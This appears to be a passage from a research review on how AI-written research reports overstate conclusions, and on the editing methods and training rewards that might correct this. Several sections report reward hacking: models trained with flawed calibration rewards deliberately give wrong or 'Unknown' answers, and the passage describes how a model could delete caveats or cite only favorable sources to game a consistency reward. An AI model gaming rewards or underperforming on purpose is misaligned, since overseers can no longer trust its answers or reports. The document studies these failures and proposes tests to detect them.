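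When R1 answered without reasoning, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.56). The researchers conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty and has to discover it by writing out alternatives. Results from a single model are too little evidence for that conclusion. Liu and colleagues also used a classifier to find useful information in the internal states of other models, though it was about whether a problem could be solved.

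*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers and became more overconfident as they reasoned for longer. The two studies measured different things. A model's confidence can become a better guide to which of its answers are more likely to be right while still being too high for all of them.

Mei and colleagues also had models reread a trace to look for flaws before giving a confidence score. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A checker should therefore first test any model used to read traces on examples with known answers. These should include some hesitant traces that ended correctly, in case the model treats every "wait" as a serious doubt.

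### Asking for the answer again

The other test gives the completed trace back to the same model to get only an answer. In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add the words "The final answer is" to the end of the reasoning and let the model complete the sentence. On five sets of maths problems, the new answer matched the original for 87.6% of correct traces but only 24.7% of incorrect ones.

If a model gets 70% of its answers right, then with these rates an answer that it repeats would have an 89% chance of being right, and an answer that it doesn't repeat would have a 28% chance. The test added only 2% to the running time in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

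If the trace has already stated an answer, repeating it at the end is weak evidence that it is right. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They found that the probability of an answer rises as the trace converges on it, whether or not it is right. In one example, the probability of "3 inches" rose steadily when the correct length was 2. By then, the probability mostly measures agreement with the model's own text. Ozaki and colleagues' confidence scores have the same weakness because they also come from the end of the trace. In Welch and colleagues' tests, agreement between separately generated answers was a more reliable guide to whether an answer was right.

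For this test, a model would repeatedly rewrite a report's conclusion from the reasoning trace instead of the body, with any passage that drafts or announces the conclusion removed. If the new conclusions say "may" or "probably" and the published one says "clearly", the reasoning didn't justify the stronger word. No one has yet validated this test or the reader test on long reports, where a conclusion can be right about the direction of an effect but wrong about its scope or certainty.

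### What a trace can and can't reveal

A trace is text that the model produces, not a log of its computation. The model performs many internal calculations for every token, but only the chosen token appears in the trace. The model can therefore settle on an answer before it writes any reasons. In about half of Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed from the one the model would have given without reasoning. A trace may include doubts that had no effect on the answer and leave out doubts that did. Training often makes this worse, because it can reward a correct answer regardless of what the trace contains.

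A trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. This limits what it can reveal about the model's confidence, but it matters less for judging the report. A good reason for doubt left unresolved in the trace counts against a firm conclusion, even if it played no part in the computation. A trace without doubts is less informative, because the model may just not have written them down.

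There is only indirect evidence on whether the summaries users see keep the doubts expressed in the full trace. Three of the seven models in Pandey and colleagues' study provided only summaries. About 35% of the summaries had no hedges, compared with 18% of the full traces from the other four models. That could mean summarizing removes hedges, but the models also differ. Over half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries had no hedges, compared with under 1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and the share of full traces without hedges ranged from 4% to 30% depending on the model.

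A fair test would compare each summary with the trace it came from. Companies could do this with their own models. Outsiders could approximate it by having a model summarize traces from open models and checking which unresolved doubts the summaries leave out. They would probably leave some out, since models often dropped qualifying phrases when they summarized medical notes for Du and colleagues. Until someone runs such a test, an unanswered doubt in a summary is a good reason to question a firm conclusion, but readers can't safely trust a conclusion just because its summary contains no doubts.

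## Correcting overstatement before a report is delivered

The easiest way to reduce overstatement is to instruct the model to avoid it, but the instruction has to be specific. Most models made broader claims in their summaries when Peters and Chin-Yee asked them generally for accuracy, while Du and colleagues' instruction to preserve uncertain statements kept some hedges from being dropped. Singha Roy and colleagues tested specific instructions on whole research reports.

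### Instructions and full documents

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 61 research questions under four conditions. Each model either searched the web as usual or worked without web search from the full text of the documents its original report had cited. In both settings, the researchers ran the model with and without extra instructions to state the conditions behind each result, point out where sources disagree, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and keep conclusive language for claims the sources clearly support. The instructions also required the model to say when the sources didn't support a conclusion.

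The table shows the share of main conclusions with a SmoothScore of 3 or more, meaning they would mislead a reader in some important way.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Combining the instructions with the documents helped more than the sum of their separate effects. For Luna, the instructions alone removed 4 percentage points and the documents alone removed 6, but together they removed 17. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 17, 10 and 36. This is probably because a model has to read about a limitation before it can report it, and even then may not mention it unless asked.

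One question was how a system that keeps learning can retain old knowledge while adapting to new tasks. With web search alone, a report concluded that protection for important parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) "should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". This scored 4 because the evidence showed that freezing parameters can work. With the documents and instructions, the new report recommended protecting useful parameters and listed freezing as one of several ways to do it, which scored 1. Singha Roy and colleagues describe the central takeaway as unchanged, but an engineer who followed the original advice would have ruled out freezing. The new version is better because it includes an option that the old one wrongly excluded, not because it is more tentative.

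Giving Luna both the documents and the instructions didn't improve every conclusion. In a comparison of two papers on training reasoning models, Luna's original conclusion called one paper's model stronger on broad benchmarks and scored 4. With the documents alone, Luna added that the papers' tests were run differently, and the conclusion scored 1. With both the documents and the instructions, the nearest matching conclusion merely called that paper "more explanatory and curation-focused", yet scored 3.

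The instructions also describe almost exactly the faults that the SmoothScore judge checks for, and the researchers don't report human scores for the new reports. It is therefore clearer that the reports improved than by how much. The models were also given their documents, whereas in practice an agent would have to open the pages itself.

### Revising a draft with extracted evidence

In a separate experiment, the researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their own finished reports without searching again, then scored the results on rubrics that experts had written for the benchmark.

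| What the model had for the revision | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 68.3 | 64.4 |
| Nothing extra | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| The cited documents | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| Evidence extracted by SmoothScore | +4.4 | +12.0 |

The extracted evidence helped the models write better reports, but the rubrics measure overall quality, not overstatement. A report could gain points by adding an important finding without correcting an overstated conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues did not report SmoothScores for the revised reports, so the experiment can't show whether the conclusions in those reports were better supported.

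The extracted evidence took up only about 11,000 tokens for Luna, compared with 117,000 for the full documents. But for a single report, collecting that evidence takes much more computation than giving the model the full documents. SmoothScore reads each cited document three times for every conclusion, and an average Luna report has about seven conclusions and nine documents, so it needs roughly 180 document readings.

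### Prompts about the model's own confidence

*MetaFaith* uses prompts intended to make a model's wording match its own confidence. Another model, such as GPT-4o, writes an instruction that the answering model receives with every question. The most effective kind of instruction describes the answering model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedges.

The *MetaFaith* prompts raised average faithfulness scores by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express uncertainty, and accuracy stayed about the same. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Human judges comparing the two kinds of answer preferred the *MetaFaith* version 83% of the time.

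The scores are less impressive than they look, because always writing "probably" would score 0.71. Both models also scored about 0.69 with prompts that gave examples of hedges but didn't mention sensing uncertainty. Most of the gain therefore came from encouraging the models to hedge, and the scores alone can't show whether they hedged the right answers.

Gani and colleagues tried the most effective kind of prompt on reasoning models, which many research agents run on. Accuracy improved, but average faithfulness barely changed, however they measured the models' confidence. They scored the wording of the reasoning traces, so the prompts might still make the final answers more faithful, but nobody appears to have shown this.

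### Attaching confidence to claims

A report can also include a numerical confidence rating for each claim. Yuan and colleagues' agent rates its confidence as it researches each part of a topic, and the finished report shows ratings after individual claims. A rating above 6 counts as high and one below 4 as low. The ratings come from a model trained for this purpose in earlier work, so anyone who wants them must use that model or train another.

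The agent scored 34.1 for report quality on a benchmark where Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 48.9. The lower score doesn't mean the ratings made the reports worse, since the agent planned and wrote with the older GPT-4o, whose search version scored only 30.7. Xu and colleagues also found that asking a search agent for its confidence after each search had little effect on its performance, even without extra training.

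Yuan and colleagues' sample report on three famous investors shows the weakness of this design. It includes the unhedged statement that Coca-Cola made up 11.07% of Berkshire Hathaway's portfolio, but gives the claim a confidence of 3. A reader who ignores the number sees only a precise, unqualified claim. Kwon found a similar problem with stored memories, where some models acted on a confidently worded sentence even though it was tagged "unverified".

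The sample's introduction and closing lines have no confidence ratings, even though the closing lines recommend the investors' methods to readers today. A hurried reader would see the report's broadest claims without any indication of confidence. The paper's abstract says that the method "significantly increases user trust", but the experiments measured accuracy, calibration and report quality, not trust.

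### Rewriting hedges to match a score

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a way to put the confidence into the sentence itself. The system works in four steps:

1. It estimates confidence in an answer. The most effective method was to generate 20 answers and count how many agree.
2. It corrects the estimate using questions with known answers. If a model's estimates are usually too high, this step lowers them.
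3. It looks up the corrected score in a list of hedges, each with a record of how certain it sounds, and picks the five closest.
4. A language model rewrites the answer using those hedges as a guide.

The correction uses a formula called Platt scaling, which converts the original confidence *p* into

σ(*w* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*)

where σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. The system learns *w* and *b* from the questions with known answers. If *w* were 0.5 and *b* were −0.5, for example, a confidence of 0.95 would become 0.73, and the system would replace a nearly certain phrase with something like "probably".

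Across five models, rewriting with the most effective confidence estimate reduced calibration error by 45–59% on three sets of questions. It also reduced by 22–66% a measure of how surprised a reader would be to learn the truth. The method did better than asking the models to hedge. It also beat giving the rewriting model the corrected score without a list of hedges, so the list seems to help.

These results come from short answers, and three small language models stood in for human readers. The same three models scored both the list of hedges and the rewritten answers, which may have favored the method. Making every answer sound equally unsure can also improve calibration, but it doesn't help readers choose between answers.

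The method would be harder to use on reports because the correction step needs claims that someone has already marked as right or wrong, and open-ended reports have no answer key. Changing the hedges also can't fix a claim that is too broad.

### An editing procedure

The methods above suggest a procedure for editing a report before anyone reads it. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its steps varies.

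| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the body from the full sources, with specific instructions | Tested on reports. More than halved the share of overstated conclusions |
| 2. List the claims in a table with their conditions and limits | Common in medical reviews, untested on model-written reports |
| 3. Choose the wording by a fixed rule | Common in medical reviews, untested on model-written reports |
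| 4. Write the conclusions last, from the table | Some agents write conclusions last, but nobody has compared this with other orders |
| 5. Have a separate checker compare the conclusions with the table and the body | Partly tested. Models can find such faults, but nobody has tested the repairs on reports |
| 6. Check again after any polishing | Partly tested. Rules reduced new overstatements but didn't prevent them |

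*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) divides a claim into the hypothesis, its strength, the boundary within which it applies, and its status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". These four parts would make useful columns for the table of claims. Medical reviewers make similar tables. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews, asks authors to explain why they lowered a certainty rating and to give the rating wherever they report the result, including in the abstract and conclusions.

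For the invented report on streetlamps, the table might look like this:

| Claim | Where it applies | Main limit | Wording for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamps cut the bill | One town, first winter | Electricity also became cheaper | The bill fell in the first winter, but cheaper electricity may explain the fall |
| They will outlast the old ones | Factory tests and a neighboring town | None serious | They will very likely outlast the old ones |
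| They have not harmed wildlife | Moths, on three nights | Too few nights to rule out a decline | Moth counts on three nights showed no drop |

The claim about how long the lamps last is unchanged because the evidence supports it. The conclusion about wildlife has no hedge, but it now matches exactly what someone counted.

A team could adapt the wording used by Cochrane, an organization that publishes medical reviews. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reproduces Cochrane's statements, which depend on both the certainty of the evidence and the size of the effect. A treatment with a small effect and high-certainty evidence "reduces" an outcome "slightly", while one with a large effect and moderate-certainty evidence "probably results in a large reduction". This prevents a writer from using a strong verb to make a small effect sound important.

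When evidence has no certainty rating, *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a review of cannabis treatments, reports only whether there was a statistically significant difference. A research agent could similarly report what a study observed without drawing a wider conclusion.

The checker should work in a separate session from the writer, because Zyskind's models caught most of the wrong claims once they checked the cited papers separately. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a checker that compares the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper, and grades how far the claims go beyond that evidence. This is close to what a report needs, but the system may need adapting because it relies on the usual structure of scientific papers.

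Asking a model to revise its own answer is less promising. *MetaFaith* tested this on five models, and faithfulness scores improved for two, fell for two and stayed the same for one. It would be better for the checker to identify the overstated conclusion, quote the passage that limits it and propose the smallest change that would fix it. SmoothScore's list of repairs, which range from adding a caveat to replacing the conclusion, could serve as a guide.

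Polishing a report can undo these corrections. *Paper Pilot* (2026) tested this by asking two models to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling", with the underlying data supplied. All 45 rewrites overstated the evidence. Rules against unsupported changes stopped the models from adding superlatives, but 60–63% of the rewrites still overstated the evidence, mostly by removing hedges. Style edits should therefore come before the final check, or the checker should compare the conclusions with the table again.

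### What editing costs

Better-supported reports tend to be longer. With full documents and instructions, Luna's reports grew to 1.4 times their original length and Sonnet 5's to 1.3 times. Revisions based on extracted evidence grew more, to 2.0 times for Luna and 2.9 times for Sonnet 5. At 2.9 times, a typical 2,100-word Sonnet 5 report would grow to about 6,000 words. More people would then read only the summary, so an editor should put the most important limits there and cut less useful material from the body.

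Another danger is that the model hedges everything. The SmoothScore judge penalizes only overstatement, so the model can improve a report's score by making its claims vaguer. "This method can work," for example, would be hard to fault because it is compatible with many failures. Singha Roy and colleagues argue that the improved reports weren't less informative, because they were longer and had only slightly fewer main conclusions. But the number of conclusions fell by about 10% for both models, and neither measure shows whether the remaining conclusions were vaguer. A study of editing should therefore count understatements too.

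Hedging a well-supported claim can lead readers to reject it. When Poelitz and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to choose which puzzle moves to hedge, people's acceptance of correct moves that were wrongly hedged fell from 87% to 49%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, a doctor might ignore a sound recommendation in a report because an editor had added "may".

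*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) examines whether the prospect of criticism makes models back away from their claims, and separately judges whether each claim was supported, overstated or a matter of interpretation. An editing procedure also needs to distinguish whether a claim was weakened from whether it was overstated. The checker should have to quote a reason for weakening a claim, just as the writer should have to quote support for making it. A team could test the checker by adding some fully supported conclusions to a draft and counting how many it weakens.

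## Training models to match conclusions to their support

Editing has to be repeated for every report, and later polishing can undo it. Training could change what the model writes in the first place. But some common training methods reward firm wording whether or not the evidence justifies it, so a developer has to deal with those rewards first.

### What training has rewarded

Developers often train chat models on a reward model's scores, so if the reward model gives hedged replies lower scores, the chat model can learn to hedge less. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on preference data. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings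 −1.86. The replies contained no answers, so the differences came from the wording alone.

The preferences in the training data were much milder. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. The researchers conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, but these figures don't account for whether the hedged texts were less accurate. If they were, the raters may have had good reason to reject them, but a reward model trained on their choices could still learn to treat any hedge as a sign of a bad answer.

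Newer reward models have the same fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led a standard leaderboard. They accept that a reward model should prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one, but it should also prefer a hedged correct answer to any wrong one. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge.

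The researchers reduced this bias without retraining the models. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. By averaging the lists for hedged answers and subtracting the average for direct ones, the researchers found a direction, *p*, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each new answer's list, *h*:

new *h* = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

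Here α sets how much to remove. With α at 1, the bias shrank in all five models, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

The fix is only partial. In another test, the researchers attached low, medium or high confidence labels to answers and checked whether the models preferred higher labels on correct ones. Removing the matching directions in full raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, so the right α differs between models. The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so this work doesn't show whether such a model would hedge in the right places.

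Reward models have a similar preference for high numbers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added random confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently preferred the higher score, even on bad answers. One of their remedies adjusts the reward during training:

reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − average) × (*s* − 0.5)

In this formula, *r* is the answer's score with the confidence statement removed, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For an answer one point below average, the signs are reversed. The method doesn't need an answer key, but a false answer can score above average if it is well written, and it would then earn more if the model stated it confidently.

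### Penalties for length

Developers sometimes penalize long answers because reward models can favor wordy ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this discourages hedging, because hedges add words. They trained a small Llama model with no length penalty and with two levels of penalty. The stronger penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170 on average. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41.

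These figures show a less accurate model stating more confidence, but they don't show that it dropped its hedges. That explanation is plausible, but a direct test would count the hedges and check which claims they had qualified.

Without the length penalty, training didn't change the model's confidence, even though the reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues had found to be biased against hedges. So a biased reward model doesn't always make the model it trains more confident. But this model had already been through chat training and may have learned to avoid hedges then. A developer who trains a model to write short summaries should check whether it shortens them by cutting the words that limit its claims.

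### Rewarding honest confidence

Reasoning models often train on questions with known answers and get 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence, the reward ignores it. One way to make the confidence count is to give a model that states confidence *p* these amounts:

- 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right
- −*p*² if the answer is wrong

Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right:

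| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model earns the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 0.6. The ordinary reward would average 0.60 in every row, so it would not favor one stated confidence over another.

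The same holds for any true chance *c*. The average reward is

*c*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *c*)*p*² = *c*² − (*p* − *c*)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *p*, equals *c*, the chance that its answer is right. Overstating or understating confidence by 0.2 lowers the average reward by 0.04. When *p* equals *c*, the average reward is *c*², so training also favors the answer most likely to be right. The average is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but only 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

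Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved these properties in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The training questions required combining facts from different paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table gives results for new questions of the same kind and for six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers with similar confidence.

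| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it did much better than ordinary training, but an average gap of 0.21 is still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

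The reward helped much more than an instruction did. When the researchers told the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward and got a similar result. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

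In a second experiment, they trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. To maximize its average score, the model should use the marker when its chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, 59% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38%. The markers would make doubts easier to find in a reasoning trace, but the reward doesn't require the final answer to mention those doubts.

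### Rewards that a model can exploit

The reward in the worked example is equivalent to one point for a right answer, minus the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Without the point for a right answer, the model could score higher by giving an answer it knew to be wrong. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would average −0.24, while a knowingly wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

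*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models learn to do this. The researchers trained three small models with a range of rewards. One reward doubled the penalty for the confidence gap, which gives a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than an honest one whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions with some of the source documents removed.

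| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Point for being right, minus the confidence penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Same, with the confidence penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Confidence penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the model's accuracy by more than half on hard questions but by only about a sixth on easy ones, as one would expect if it was giving up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Some of the models learned to reply "Unknown" with zero confidence. In a research report, "unknown" may be the correct conclusion, but these rewards counted it as a wrong answer.

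Tan and colleagues also designed some rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the opposite. The trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction, so a developer worried about overstatement might choose a reward that is harsher on overconfidence. But the harshest of these rewards also cut accuracy on the easier problems in one maths dataset from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it gives a model no reason to answer wrongly. Proving that honesty gets the highest reward therefore doesn't guarantee that training will produce an honest model.

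### Confidence in longer texts

All these methods attach one confidence score to one short answer. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained two models to write a factual description and rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. During training, another model checks each sentence against reference documents. For a stated confidence *p*, the reward is based on ln(*p*) if the sentence is true and ln(1 − *p*) if it is false. A false sentence therefore gets a penalty of 0.92 at a confidence of 0.6 and 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99.

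The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on topics similar to those in training. The model was trained with the version of the training that scores the model's own new texts. LUQ is an earlier method that generates several texts and checks how much they agree.

| Method | Calibration error | Rank correlation with factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| LUQ | 0.22 | 0.57 |
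| LoVeC | 0.08 | 0.63 |

The untrained model's scores had almost no relation to which sentences were accurate, so they would not help a reader choose what to check, even though its calibration error was the lowest. LoVeC's scores were useful for that, and they took about a twentieth as long to produce as LUQ's. On biographies, which the researchers had not used in training, LoVeC also had a lower calibration error than the untrained model, at 0.11 compared with 0.24.

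The training covers only facts that the checker can look up, such as "the clinic lengthened its opening hours in April." "The reminders caused the fall in missed appointments" is an inference, and it may not appear in any reference document. The scores also appear beside the sentences and don't change their wording, so readers can ignore the scores, as they can the ratings in Yuan and colleagues' reports.

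A reward like this could also encourage padding. Obviously true sentences can safely get a score of 10, so a model could improve its average by writing more of them. Zhang and colleagues added rewards for being informative and found no loss of length or accuracy.

### Rewarding what the reader learns

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, reward a text for its effect on a reader's predictions. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its texts let readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

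The training has two stages. First, the model writes many versions of a paragraph on the same topic, and a second model merges them into one whose wording reflects how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the versions name one band and 5% name another, the merged paragraph might call the first very likely and mention the second as a possibility. The researchers then train the original model to write such paragraphs directly.

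In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph, and a reader uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer. If a medical note leads a doctor to put 20% on the true diagnosis, the reward is −1.61. A more cautious note that leads the doctor to put 60% on it raises the reward to −0.51.

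The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with this method. It was much better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement held for scientific and biomedical questions and for biographies, though the training included none of these. Llama 2 7B is an old model, and it wrote paragraphs rather than research reports.

This method suits conclusions better than counting hedges does, because adding "probably" doesn't raise the reward by itself, and a vague sentence doesn't help a reader predict anything. A developer could adapt the method by showing the reader only a report's conclusion. A caveat in the body would then affect the reward only if the conclusion reflected it.

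### A failed attempt and its cause

Training a model on its own consistency can fail badly if the examples are one-sided. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) wanted to teach Google's Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflected how reliably it could answer a question. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and Cacioli converted the number of correct answers for each question into a target confidence between 5% and 95%. Cacioli then trained the model on one answer to each question, paired with that question's target.

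Cacioli published the plan in advance, including a rule that the training set would contain only questions whose most common answer was correct. After training, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The rule left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%, so the model learned to output 95% almost every time.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli restored the other 893 questions and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with shuffled targets stayed near chance. But the model's stated confidence was nearly always 5% or 95%, the answers with 95% confidence were right only 77% of the time, and overall accuracy was still about 50%. The method also needs an answer key to count correct answers, and most research questions don't have one.

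A developer might train a model to imitate excellent reports with well-supported conclusions. If nearly all the conclusions were firm because the evidence was strong, the model could learn to write firm conclusions without learning what justifies them. The training set also needs reports that draw suitably cautious conclusions from weak evidence.

### Rewards that check whether conclusions follow

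Two recent training methods reward something close to consistency between a conclusion and its reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models to respond safely, uses a judge that compares the final answer with the reasoning trace. An answer gets 0.4 points if every conclusion strictly follows from the trace, 0.2 if it makes minor leaps and 0 if it contradicts the trace. The judge assesses whether the answer follows from the reasoning, so it might give the full 0.4 points to an answer that changed "probably" to "clearly".

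*Thomson* (2026) describes a reward for training a model to write reports. A judge checks each claim against the evidence. If the evidence doesn't directly support a claim, a second step checks whether the claim follows logically from others the report has already established. The second step is sensible for conclusions, which often have no single source. But the reward tests only whether a claim has support, not whether its wording matches the strength of that support.

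### A proposed reward for consistency

A reward for matching the strength of a conclusion to its support could use the two scores from the protocol for measuring the gap in a finished report: the conclusion's decisiveness, *d*, and the highest probability that the body supports, *b*. The following design is a proposal. The simplest reward is

1 − (*d* − *b*)²

A model could easily exploit this, because it writes both the body and the conclusion. In the invented report on streetlamps, the town's electricity bill fell after it installed new lamps, but electricity also became cheaper. Suppose the sources support a probability of 0.60 that the lamps cut the bill. If the model left the price of electricity out of the body and concluded that the lamps "clearly" cut the bill, the body and conclusion would still agree.

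The remedy is to anchor both texts to the sources. If *s* is the probability that the sources support, and *u* is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the report answers the question, a better reward is

*u* − (*d* − *s*)² − (*b* − *s*)²

A conclusion and body that both match the sources also match each other. The table shows the value of each reward for five versions of the report, again with invented numbers.

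| Version | *d* | *b* | *s* | *u* | Consistency only | Anchored to sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the conclusion is overstated | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Caveat also deleted from the body | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Everything is hedged | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Conclusion is vague | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

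The vague version might say that "the new lamps affected the town's electricity costs". The sources strongly support that claim, so checking it against them reveals no problem. Its vagueness lowers only the score for answering the question.

Comparing the conclusion directly with the sources prevents a model from lowering its penalty by spreading an exaggeration over two steps, from sources to body and from body to conclusion. If each step were penalized separately, a gap of 0.35 in one step would incur a penalty of 0.35², or about 0.12. Two gaps of 0.175 would incur only about 0.06 in total, though the conclusion would be just as overstated.

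The penalties also need enough weight. In the table, an overstated conclusion still earns 0.88, so a reward model that added 0.2 for firm wording would outweigh the penalty. But if the penalties are too heavy, the model might learn to avoid hard questions, as in Tan and colleagues' experiments, in this case by writing conclusions that say very little.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this trade-off in long answers. Rewards that strictly penalized unsupported claims made the answers better supported but less complete. Rewards for covering the important points had the opposite effect. Their definition of coverage would help here. For each question, they list the points a useful answer must include and the optional ones, so a model can't earn credit for length or irrelevant detail.

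Penalizing hedges directly is a worse solution. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, counts phrases from a fixed list of hedges and allows more of them in longer captions. Each hedge over the limit cuts the remaining reward by about 9.5%, so five extra hedges cut it by about 39% in total. This may stop a captioning model from hedging everything to avoid errors, but it would also penalize a report that honestly hedges many uncertain findings.

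### Anchoring to sources and to the truth

The sources are a reliable basis for judging support only if the model can't choose them freely. A model that cited two favorable studies and ignored two unfavorable ones would seem to have strong support. During training, the judge should therefore estimate *s* from a fixed set of documents, or from a separate search, rather than from the report's own citations.

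Medical reviews could supply good training material. The experts who write them have already rated the certainty of each finding under GRADE, usually after reading every relevant study. A developer could hide the review, give the model the studies and compare the wording of its conclusions with the experts' ratings. This method would depend less on a judge's estimate of what the evidence supports, but it would cover only one kind of question.

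Even a complete set of sources can be misleading, and a model trained only to match its sources would learn to repeat their errors with as much confidence as the sources support. Some training questions should therefore have known outcomes. For example, a developer could give the model only the early studies of a treatment and ask it whether later large trials confirmed the benefit. The developer would then apply the calibrated reward from the worked example, with the decisiveness of the conclusion in place of *p*.

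### Tests that would expose gaming

A developer should test the trained model with judges and questions that played no part in training. Each way of exploiting the reward calls for a different test:

| What the model may have learned | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| To delete caveats from the body | Plant a serious limitation in one source and check whether the body and conclusion mention it |
| To hedge everything | Prepare strong and weak versions of the same evidence and check whether the wording changes |
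| To write vague conclusions | Show people only the conclusion and ask them specific questions that it should answer |
| To cite only favorable sources | Have someone else search for contrary evidence |
| To please one particular judge | Have people and an unrelated model score a sample |

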